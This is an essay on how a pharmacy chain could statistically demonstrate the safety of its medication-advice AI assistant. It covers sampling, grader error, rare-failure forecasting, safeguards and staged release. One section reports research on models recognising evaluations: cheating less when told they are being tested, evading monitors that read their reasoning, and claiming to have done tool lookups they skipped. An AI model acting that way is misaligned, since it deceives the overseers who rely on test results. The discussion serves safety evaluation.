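A firm unfamiliar with these methods may still have trouble calling them cutting-edge research. Chaudhary and colleagues say major companies already evaluate models with statistical certification, citing Amazon's technical report on its Nova 2 models. One company's report does not make a method common practice, which is what would matter under Choi's account of the prudent modeler. But the Clopper-Pearson formula was more than 90 years old when the pharmacy chain released its assistant, and factories have long used acceptance sampling, so novelty would not excuse the chain for guessing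 its sample size.

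## Where language models break the sampling assumptions

A run of 2,995 conversations with no failures supports a 0.1% limit only under four assumptions: each conversation is an independent trial, the conversations resemble real use, the graders make no mistakes, and the assistant responds to testers the same way it responds to patients. Any of these assumptions can fail with a language model, and a bigger test of the same kind usually doesn't fix the problem.

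### Three hundred questions asked ten times

Suppose the pharmacy chain's engineers know that the assistant's answers vary, so they write 300 questions and ask each one ten times. None of the 3,000 conversations contains a serious failure, so the zero-failure rule appears to put the failure rate below 0.1%.

Treating all 3,000 runs as independent overstates the evidence because the ten runs of each prompt have so much in common. If the assistant answers a prompt about ibuprofen safely once, it will probably do so nine more times, and none of those runs shows how it handles methotrexate. Results vary between prompts because some are harder than others, and between runs of one prompt because the model is nondeterministic. The intraclass correlation, r, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. At r = 1, each prompt either always passes or always fails,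 so nine of its ten runs add no information. At r = 0, every prompt has the same chance of failing, and all 3,000 runs count as independent evidence.

Survey researchers have corrected for this since the 1960s, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies their method to language models. The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

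design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of runs per prompt. The effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by the design effect. If r is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, and the 3,000 conversations are equivalent to about 366 independent ones. By the rule of three, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.8%, or from 50 serious failures a month to about 400.

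The division is only a rough guide. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own failure probability. For the pharmacy's test, that model gives a bound of about 0.6%, still six times the bound the engineers thought they had shown.

Asking each question 100 times would multiply the grading cost by ten but raise the effective sample only from 366 to 374. Drawing 3,000 different conversations independently from the operational profile and running each once would give an effective sample of 3,000. That sample would reflect both the model's randomness and the variety among patients, so estimating the overall failure rate requires no repeats. Repeats are useful for studying the model's answers to a particular question, for example to check that a fix for children's doses works.

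Prompts that look different can be clustered too. An engineer might write 30 templates ("Can I take X with alcohol?") and fill each with 100 drug names. If r within a template is only 0.05, the 3,000 questions give about as much information as 500 independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this effect by comparing pairs of leading models on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, with its 14 subjects as clusters. The median design effect was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5, since the gap between those two models came mostly from a few subjects. The correlation for that pair was under 0.04, but it had a large effect because the average subject had 859 questions.

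Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate standard errors that allow for such groups. These standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that test sets for language models often draw on only two to ten sources. With so few, the standard errors tend to be too small, and the known corrections still depend on which sources happen to be in the sample. For example, if three pharmacists wrote all the questions, the chain knows little about what a fourth would have asked.

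A report can also confuse the failure rate per prompt with the rate per response. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 harmful prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The rate per prompt was about 1.2%, but users receive individual responses. The rate per response could have been anywhere from about 0.2%, if one response to each of the four prompts failed, to 1.2%, if all five did.

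Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures for leading models and found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the disclosures reported how far the trials depended on each other. Normal practice would be a weak excuse for a defendant that omitted these counts, because a firm can report them at almost no cost.

### What repeated runs have shown

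Several researchers have run the same safety tests many times to see how much the results vary. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five runs of one safety benchmark on the same models at a temperature of 0.7. The scores varied enough that chance could have changed a researcher's conclusion.

Larsen asked how often a single run gives the same label as the majority of 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the answer was 92.5%. Three runs agreed with the majority 95.1% of the time, and ten runs 97.8%. But the 20 runs covered four temperatures, so some of the disagreement came from changing the settings. A firm that always uses one temperature should look at the results for that temperature, which Larsen compared with the majority of five runs:

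| Runs per prompt | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

Larsen concludes that single-run tests are insufficient for judging safety. That is right if the aim is to label individual prompts, but single runs can still give an accurate overall failure rate, because chance passes and failures balance out on average across many prompts.

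The majority label is also an odd standard for safety. In one of Larsen's examples, a model was asked to reproduce a copyrighted passage. It refused in ten runs, partly answered in seven and fully answered in three. The majority label is "refuse", but at those rates, about 150 of 1,000 people making the request would get the full passage. A single run that produced a full answer would count as a disagreement with the "ground truth", even though it is a real failure. The chain should record how many runs of each question failed, as well as the majority label.

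Instability varied widely by topic. By Larsen's threshold, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. If so, a pharmacy should expect the most variation in answers to its hardest questions, such as whether a mild interaction justifies skipping a dose.

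Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used fewer prompts but ran each one more times. The study gave four models 90 risky prompts, five from each of 18 categories. A shallow test ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, and a deep test ran each 100 times. The models scored between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1 on the shallow test. Every model had fewer prompts with no failures in the deep test, which was almost inevitable because 100 runs offer many more chances to fail than three.

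At temperature zero, Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful outputs in 5.4% of runs and GPT-OSS 20B in 1.3%, so Gemma looked about four times as dangerous. The ratio rose to 11 when Broadwater also counted answers that should have been refusals, and fell to 2.5 when gibberish counted as well. GPT-OSS failed less often as the temperature rose, from about 8% of runs at zero to about 3% at 0.8, so a firm that lowers the temperature as a precaution has to test whether it helped.

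Each model produced 9,000 responses at temperature zero, but from only 90 prompts. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt (r) were 0.8, the responses would give about as much information as 112 independent trials. Broadwater acknowledges that treating them as independent may understate the uncertainty. When comparing temperatures, the study instead resampled whole prompts, which avoids most of the problem.

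### Drawing the test from real use

The chain's best source of test conversations is its own records of what patients ask, such as phone and website transcripts. A random sample of those records approximates the operational profile, though people may ask a chat assistant things they would not ask a pharmacist aloud.

A purely random sample leaves small groups almost untested. If 2% of conversations concern children's doses, a sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them, and 60 results without a failure rule out only failure rates above 5%. Dividing the profile into groups, called strata, and sampling each separately solves this problem. The chain might use strata for children, pregnant patients, people who take ten or more drugs, and people who write in Spanish.

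It then has to weight the results by each group's share of real use. Suppose the chain tests 1,000 conversations about children and finds ten moderate failures, and tests 2,000 others and finds one. Pooling the results gives 11 in 3,000, or 0.37%. The weighted estimate is

0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.05% = 0.069%

The pooled figure is more than five times the assistant's overall failure rate. The weighted figure is within the chain's limit of one in 1,000, but it does not show the 1% failure rate for children. An evidence file therefore needs the result for each stratum as well as the total.

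Long conversations need their own stratum because testers tend to stop early. Suppose 2% of 50,000 monthly conversations run past 30 messages. If every test ends at 20, the tests provide no evidence about those 1,000 conversations, and the assistant could fail in all of them while passing every test.

Hostile users choose their inputs to cause a failure, and they can try again. An attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Larsen looked at prompts that had obtained full compliance at least once and estimated that, for the median prompt, an attacker would need only two attempts. A failure rate averaged over ordinary patients is almost useless for predicting how often hostile users will succeed, so the chain should report attack tests separately.

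Those tests are hard to count. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A failed attack is also hard to interpret without knowing how good the attacker is. Suppose the same expert would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely with the acceptable model (90% against 10%), which is substantial evidence that the model is acceptable. If the expert would instead break the acceptable model 85% of the time, a failed attempt is only 1.5 times as likely with that model (15% against 10%). Kaur recommends trying the attack on a model known to be unsafe, and notes that laboratories often have such models but almost never publish the results.

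Public benchmarks cannot replace a sample of real use, because their writers pick prompts for being difficult or dangerous rather than drawing them at random from what users send. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. They might still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but there is no large public collection of attacks to check them against.

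A clean benchmark result does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the benchmark questions resemble the ones users ask. The assistant could answer every benchmark question correctly and still get every question about weekly methotrexate wrong, if the benchmark has none. The developer's witness may be able to explain why the benchmark is relevant to pharmacies, but that explanation is separate evidence from the benchmark result.

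A vendor can also publish results for a model that the deployer never receives. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the language model that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. Apple's published results were for a task-specialised version that those developers cannot use. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist, the available model confidently invented an answer 69% of the time. It also refused 18% of harmless summary requests.

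### When the grader is wrong

Paying pharmacists to grade the 29,956 conversations needed for a 0.01% limit would cost about $105,000, so the chain will want a language model to do most of the grading. Such graders err in both directions. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the share of answers that the grader flags is its correct catches plus its false alarms:

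flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 2% of answers and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The estimated failure rate is 0.01 / 0.79, or 1.27%. If the specificity is really 98.5%, the estimate falls to 0.64%. At 98%, false alarms alone would explain every flag, and the estimate would be zero.

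A difference of half a percentage point in specificity therefore halves the estimate. To measure specificity to within a quarter of a point, pharmacists would have to check about 6,000 acceptable answers, at a cost of about $21,000. The result would also apply only to similar answers, since a grader that rarely raises false alarms in English may raise many in Spanish.

Larsen's data show how much a failure count can depend on the choice of grader. Two language models graded the same 35,005 responses with the same instructions. Their labels matched on 89.1% of the responses, but one model labeled 1,955 responses as full compliance with a harmful request and the other labeled 2,915. A firm that chose its grader after seeing both totals could cut its reported failures by a third.

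Asking one grader repeatedly helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings of the same answer. Ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Feng and colleagues designed their certification test to address this problem. People and the model grader label the same small random set of answers, and comparing their labels gives estimates of the grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate. The grader alone then labels a much larger set. The method converts the failure limit into a limit on flags, rather than correcting the result, and lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty about the grader.

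Suppose the limit is 25%, and people find 25 failures among 100 answers. The grader flags 20 of those failures and one of the 75 acceptable answers. At those rates, it would flag about 21% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 answers in the larger set, the method certifies a model only if the grader flags fewer than about 17% of them. Most of this four-point margin comes from estimating the grader's sensitivity from only 25 failures, so grading more answers by machine would barely reduce it.

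In tests on toxic comments and chatbot replies, Feng and colleagues' method kept the rate of wrongful certification near the intended 5%. With a good grader, it certified safe models more often than a test that used the human labels alone, but with a poor grader it could do worse. Other methods that combine the same data differently usually certified safe models even more often, but they reveal less about the grader's mistakes.

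The grader's benefit shrinks quickly as failures become rarer. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the grader is worth using. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity meets it when certifying that a model with a true failure rate of 20% is below a limit of 25%. For a model with a rate of 0.05% and a limit of 0.1%, the same grader misses the condition by a factor of more than 30, because even slight uncertainty about its false-alarm rate is large compared with such a low failure rate. They also warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

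For serious failures, the chain would do better to have pharmacists regrade every answer the grader flags. That removes the false alarms, so the only remaining grading errors are the failures the grader missed. At 80% sensitivity, about 37,400 conversations without a confirmed failure would support the 0.01% limit. The grader would flag about 374 acceptable answers, which pharmacists could check for around $1,300.

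This saves nearly all of the $105,000, but the result depends heavily on the estimate of the grader's sensitivity. The chain could measure sensitivity by planting 100 dangerous answers among ordinary ones. If the grader catches 80, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would raise the requirement to about 41,600 conversations. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A tenfold overdose stands out, but the grader could easily miss an answer that is dangerous only because of a kidney problem mentioned 20 messages earlier. Pharmacists can miss that too, so at least two of them should independently grade a sample of the unflagged answers.

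### Models that recognise a test

Some language models, unlike a heat sealer, can behave better when they are being inspected. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or reward it metagaming. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reported that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testers often rely on that reasoning to tell whether a model has recognised the test, so the measured rates may be too low.

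A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the difference can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work in one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the line's effect differed so much between the two versions that a firm can't assume an older model's results carry over.

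The effect on test evidence can be large. Suppose the assistant recognises a share a of test conversations, never fails in those, and fails at its normal rate in the rest. The true rate in use is then

true rate = observed rate / (1 − a)

If a is 41%, an upper bound of 0.1% becomes 0.17%. If a is 95%, it becomes 2%, or 1,000 failures a month. If the assistant recognises every test, clean results cannot put an upper bound on its failure rate with patients, however many there are. On independence, Kaur notes that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, thousands of trials may reveal little more than that strategy.

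How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. A model that doesn't know the maximum dose of a rare drug won't learn it by noticing that a pharmacist is testing it, though it might refuse to answer or check more carefully. The danger is greater when the model could have done better, for example when it skips a slow prescription lookup and claims to have made it. A pharmacy whose assistant uses tools therefore has more reason to worry than one whose assistant only reads from a leaflet.

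Developers have begun to qualify their own results. In September 2026 OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. A deployer that cites the card as proof of safety would struggle to explain why it ignored this warning. Once a vendor has published such a finding, the deployer can hardly claim the problem was unforeseeable.

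The chain can make its tests harder to recognise by using real patients' wording, including spelling mistakes, and by sending test conversations through the same servers and tools as live ones. It should remove giveaways such as a patient named "Test User 7" or a prescription record with only one drug. It can also check the test results against a review of live conversations after release.

It can also repeat peralice's experiment cheaply by running a few hundred conversations twice, once with a line announcing a test. If the assistant looks up prescriptions more often with that line, its ordinary test results may also be too favourable. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have treated both versions as tests.

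## Failures too rare for ordinary testing

Some wrong answers in the pharmacy's "serious" class, such as telling a patient to take methotrexate every day, are worse than the rest. The chain might want the assistant to make mistakes like that in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, though even that rate would allow about six a year. Under the zero-failure rule, the chain would need 299,572 independent conversations without such a mistake to show at 95% confidence that the assistant meets this target. That is about as many conversations as patients have in six months, and grading them would cost about $1.05 million.

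### The limit for aircraft software

Engineers met this problem long before language models. The best-known statement of it is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

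Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. Extending the trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

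Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. A medication assistant is closer to this exception than an autopilot is, because servers can run many test conversations at once. But Butler and Finelli also note that the tester has to decide whether each answer is correct, which accounts for most of the pharmacy's testing cost.

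Littlewood and Strigini express the limit in a form that a jury could follow. Suppose an assessor starts out knowing nothing about a program's reliability and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after a run with no serious failures, there is a 50% chance that another run of the same length will also have none. If the pharmacy's assistant completes 29,956 test conversations without a serious failure, enough to meet the 0.01% limit, the chance of getting through next month's 50,000 conversations without one is still only 37%.

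An assessor can be more confident only by using other evidence, such as the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini show that such evidence adds less confidence than one might hope. If a developer's last ten products all met their targets, an assessor who started from ignorance should put the chance that the next one will too at 11/12, or about 92%. This assumes the new product resembles the old ones.

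*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but states that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. A plaintiff would therefore have trouble arguing that the pharmacy chain should have run a million-dollar test. The chain would have just as much trouble defending a claimed failure rate of one in 100,000 if it had tested only 3,000 conversations.

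### What 271 million driverless miles have shown

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for driverless cars. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. That distance is not enough to show a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, although the website Live in the Future describes it that way. A fleet that was 20% safer would have an average of 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles, and only a 9% chance of having none.

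Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost that far, with 271.3 million miles covered without a human driver by the end of June 2026. When the company was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. Waymo now drives much more. Its total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so it added roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, it would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

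Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the reductions it publishes.

| Harm | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
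| Death alone | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Too few miles to tell |

For serious injuries, the gap in evidence has closed. Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes, but its upper confidence bound is about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Researchers outside Waymo have also found a benefit. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reached its conclusion after researchers removed duplicate records and about a quarter of the reported crashes, including some in which no real crash took place.

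Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. Driving 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died, and even that depends on what counts as a failure. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August, in which another car hit the man first. Dallas is outside the five areas in Waymo's data. In one of those areas, a death like this would count as a failure whatever the Waymo had done, because the comparison ignores fault.

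The overall figures also cover less than they seem to. Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but human drivers would average only 1.9 over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time. The comparison combines many versions of the software, so it doesn't establish how safe the newest one is. It also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven much less, so the excellent record on city streets was no evidence about how its cars would handle freeway construction zones. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the order followed encounters with such zones on Highway 101.

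Waymo says these data are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. For that, it relies on a safety case, a structured argument it prepares before releasing a new configuration. It needed a basis for release other than driving data because it had to put cars on the road to collect that data. A pharmacy chain deciding whether to release its first assistant has no comparable record of use and needs another way to learn about rare failures.

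### Testing where failures are likely

Random testing wastes effort if failures cluster in a few kinds of question. Importance sampling means testing those questions more often than they occur in use, then giving each failure less weight to compensate. If P(x) is the chance of drawing question x in real use and Q(x) is the chance of drawing it in the test, the estimated failure rate from n tests is

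(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Suppose questions about methotrexate and other weekly drugs make up 1% of real use, and the chain devotes half of a 10,000-conversation test to them. They are 50 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure on them counts as 0.02 of a failure. If 40 of these conversations fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate in real use is 40 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 0.008%. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 real conversations would have a 45% chance of containing no failures.

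A single failure in the other half of the test, which covers ordinary drugs, would count as 1.98 failures and raise the estimate from 0.008% to 0.028%. Even with no failures in 5,000 conversations about ordinary drugs, the failure rate in such conversations could still be 0.06%. Importance sampling can measure, with relatively few tests, a danger that the chain already suspects, but it can't rule out danger in areas the chain tested lightly.

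Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used a program to find the inputs where failures were concentrated. They took nine school maths problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. The program first drew versions uniformly. It then made the names and numbers that appeared in failures more likely to be drawn in the next round, and repeated this ten times. Every version always had some chance of being drawn, so no region was excluded from testing.

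This worked because the failures were surprisingly concentrated around particular numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept getting 35 × 43 wrong, and 81% of its failures on another problem involved the number 35.

In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many inputs as Kim and colleagues' method to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. This was for one model on one problem, using the majority answer from 16 runs. With four runs, uniform sampling needed only 1.06 times as many. For the other combinations of model and problem, the saving ranged from nothing to about 17-fold. Majority voting removes random errors and leaves systematic ones, which are easier to find. A patient would receive the answer from a single run, so Kim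 and colleagues would expect their method to be less effective for the pharmacy.

The "five nines" in the paper's title is also ambitious. It means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, but the measured failure rates ran from about 0.025% to 2.6%. The paper left out cases with too few failures to study. Its inputs were uniform rather than drawn from real use, and a computer could check every answer. A firm that cited the 156-fold figure to defend a small test of medical advice would need to show that its own failures cluster as tightly, and it would need a grader as reliable as a computer checking arithmetic.

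Even so, the search could be worthwhile. If it repeatedly found failures involving one drug, the chain could send questions about that drug to a pharmacist straight away, whatever the overall failure rate.

### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

Asking a model the same question many times can help predict rare failures, though it adds little to an estimate of the average failure rate. A model that passes a question once might fail it one time in 20 or one time in a million, and only repeated runs can distinguish the two. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability of failure on each question in a small set, then used the highest values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

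They found that if p is the failure probability of the riskiest question among n, then −ln(p) shrinks roughly as a power of n. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions produces a dangerous dose 0.0045% of the time, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so 0.67% of the time. Then −ln(p) has halved, from 10 to 5. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in n, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will fail 8% of the time and the riskiest of 100,000, 29%. The chain could have asked each of the 1,000 questions once without seeing a dangerous dose.

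Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest requests in each small set, used it to forecast the result for a larger set, and compared the forecast with the actual result. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all set sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

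If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, then when it predicts that the worst question will fail 1% of the time, the true rate could be 0.1% or 10%. The forecasts also depend on just ten data points, and Jones and colleagues never tried to predict failures across more than a thousand times as many questions as their test sets contained. They assumed that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution, which would be false if patients began using the assistant for something new or attackers changed their methods.

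In a lawsuit, a forecast of how often a rare failure will occur is better evidence that the firm foresaw the failure than that the model was safe. A low forecast gives modest support to the decision to release the model, while a high one shows that the firm expected the failure before anyone saw it.

### What an attack proves

A tester can also search for failures deliberately, by rewording a question until the assistant gives a dangerous answer. One success proves that the failure exists, but not how often it will occur in use. If a tester tries 5,000 wordings and one leads the assistant to recommend a daily dose of methotrexate, the rate among patients could still be far from one in 5,000, because they might type that wording every day or never.

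Jones and colleagues warn that a search can turn up failures so rare that they would never occur in use, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Importance sampling avoids this problem because the tester knows how likely each question was in the test and in use, while someone following hunches usually knows neither likelihood.

After a successful attack, the chain knows about the danger and should block that kind of answer if it can do so cheaply, even if it doesn't know how often such answers occur.

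### Taking the number away from the model

If the pharmacy chain can't measure how often a rare failure occurs, it can change the system so that less depends on that rate. The National Academies recommend stating explicitly what a system must be relied on to do, and separating the crucial properties from the desirable ones. Here, one crucial property might be that no dose above the reference maximum reaches a patient without a pharmacist's approval.

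Ordinary code can enforce most of that. The model works out the patient's age and which drug they are asking about. The code then looks up the dose in a table and writes the sentence that contains the number. The same inputs always give the same dose, and with 500 drugs and four age groups, an engineer can check all 2,000 combinations. A filter applied to the model's finished answer is weaker, since it has to recognise "two with breakfast and two at bedtime" as four tablets.

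For code this simple, an engineer can go further and prove mathematically that no route through the program sends out a dose above the limit. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, and a dose limit is a very small one. They also identified the main weakness, which is that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and not to the world. If the table wrongly lists methotrexate as a daily drug, the proof remains valid and the patient is still in danger. The model might also confuse two drugs with similar names, and the code would then supply the wrong drug at that drug's usual dose.

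The chain therefore still needs to test the model, but for a narrower set of errors. It could also require a pharmacist to approve the riskiest answers. If these make up 4% of conversations, a pharmacist would read 2,000 a month, which would take 100 hours and cost $7,000. But a pharmacist who has approved 1,999 good answers may not read the next one carefully. The chain can check for this by occasionally planting a wrong answer and recording whether the pharmacist catches it.

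### When failure rates can be multiplied

Suppose the filter misses 10% of dangerous answers and the pharmacist misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply these and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(pharmacist misses, given that the filter missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the two safeguards fail independently. If a tenth of dangerous answers are hard to spot, and each safeguard misses 91% of those and 1% of the rest, each still misses 10% overall. But 8.3% of dangerous answers then get past both, more than eight times the 1% expected if the failures were independent.

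In this example neither safeguard influences the other, and they fail together only because the same answers are difficult for both. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Experiments had shown that using several versions improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently. Safeguards can also share a cause of failure more directly, for example if the filter and the pharmacist both rely on the same faulty reference table. Multiplying failure probabilities would be particularly hard to justify for two language models from the same vendor, one answering and one checking.

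The chain can't easily show by testing that its two safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at very low failure rates, because the tester would have to observe both safeguards failing together, which happens too rarely to measure. The chain could plant a few hundred wrong answers and count how many get past both safeguards, but that would reveal only a large overlap in the errors they miss.

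Simple code offers a partial solution. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes systems that pair a complex component, which will sometimes fail, with one simple enough that it might be perfect. Whether the simple component contains a fault doesn't vary from patient to patient, so a fault is no more likely to be present on hard questions than on easy ones. The assessor can then calculate the system's chance of failure by multiplying the complex component's failure rate by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, provided that doubts about the two are unrelated.

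If the model proposes an excessive dose once in 5,000 conversations, and there is a 1% chance that the dose limit has a fault, the chance that an excessive dose gets through in any given conversation is at most one in 500,000. A court shouldn't treat that figure as a rate anyone would observe, because either the limit works and no excessive doses get through, or it has a fault and as many as one conversation in 5,000 could contain one. The 1% is also a judgment, so the evidence file should include the proof, the review of the table and whatever else supports it.

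### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people a mistake can affect while those responsible are still learning how the system behaves. Waymo begins driverless service in a new city with its own employees as passengers. In Dallas, it then invited people from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August. It also planned driverless tests on the freeways before offering those routes to the public. Koopman credits the company for expanding slowly, which some people criticised at the time.

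The pharmacy could first offer the assistant to its own staff, then to 1% of patients, which would mean 500 conversations a month. If the assistant makes a serious error once in 5,000 conversations, the chance of one occurring in that month is about 10%, whereas a full release could be expected to produce ten. A pharmacist could read all 500 conversations for $1,750 and phone any patient who had received bad advice.

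Five hundred conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above 0.6%, so an early stage can't show that the assistant meets its limit for serious failures. It can catch a gross fault that the tests missed, such as a prescription lookup that fails for every patient at one branch. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough guide to how fast to expand. A stage no longer than the failure-free record so far has at least an even chance of finishing without a failure. If the chain doubled its total number of conversations at each stage, it would go from 500 to 50,000 in about seven stages.

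Before each step, the chain should write down what would make it stop or go back, and then monitor the results closely enough to notice if that happens. A new kind of use should start again at the first stage, because a clean record with adults asking about their own prescriptions does not show that the model handles children's doses safely, just as Waymo's record on city streets did not show that its cars could handle construction zones on Highway 101.

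## Logs that let others reconstruct what happened

Some dangerous answers will reach patients despite testing, safeguards and a gradual release. When one does, the patient, the chain, the vendor and perhaps a jury will want to know how it happened. Much of what they can find out depends on the log, a record of events that software makes automatically as it runs.

### Reconstruction, replay and estimation

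People use logs for three purposes that are easy to confuse. Reconstruction means working out what happened on one occasion, including what the patient typed, what the assistant looked up and which safeguards the answer passed. Replay means running the system again and getting exactly the same output. Estimation means finding out how often the system would make the same mistake in the same situation.

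Nondeterminism makes it hard to replay an event, but engineers can still reconstruct it without running the model, because the log already contains the model's answer. They can also estimate how often the model fails by running it many times on the recorded context and counting the failures. Variation between runs doesn't interfere with this estimate, because it is what they are trying to measure.

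Replaying an output exactly requires the same seed, the same model, arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on batch size, and usually the same hardware. A seed is a number that starts the software's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of random draws. The arithmetic routines matter because a seed doesn't control the rounding differences that come from batching. The vendor controls nearly all of these conditions.

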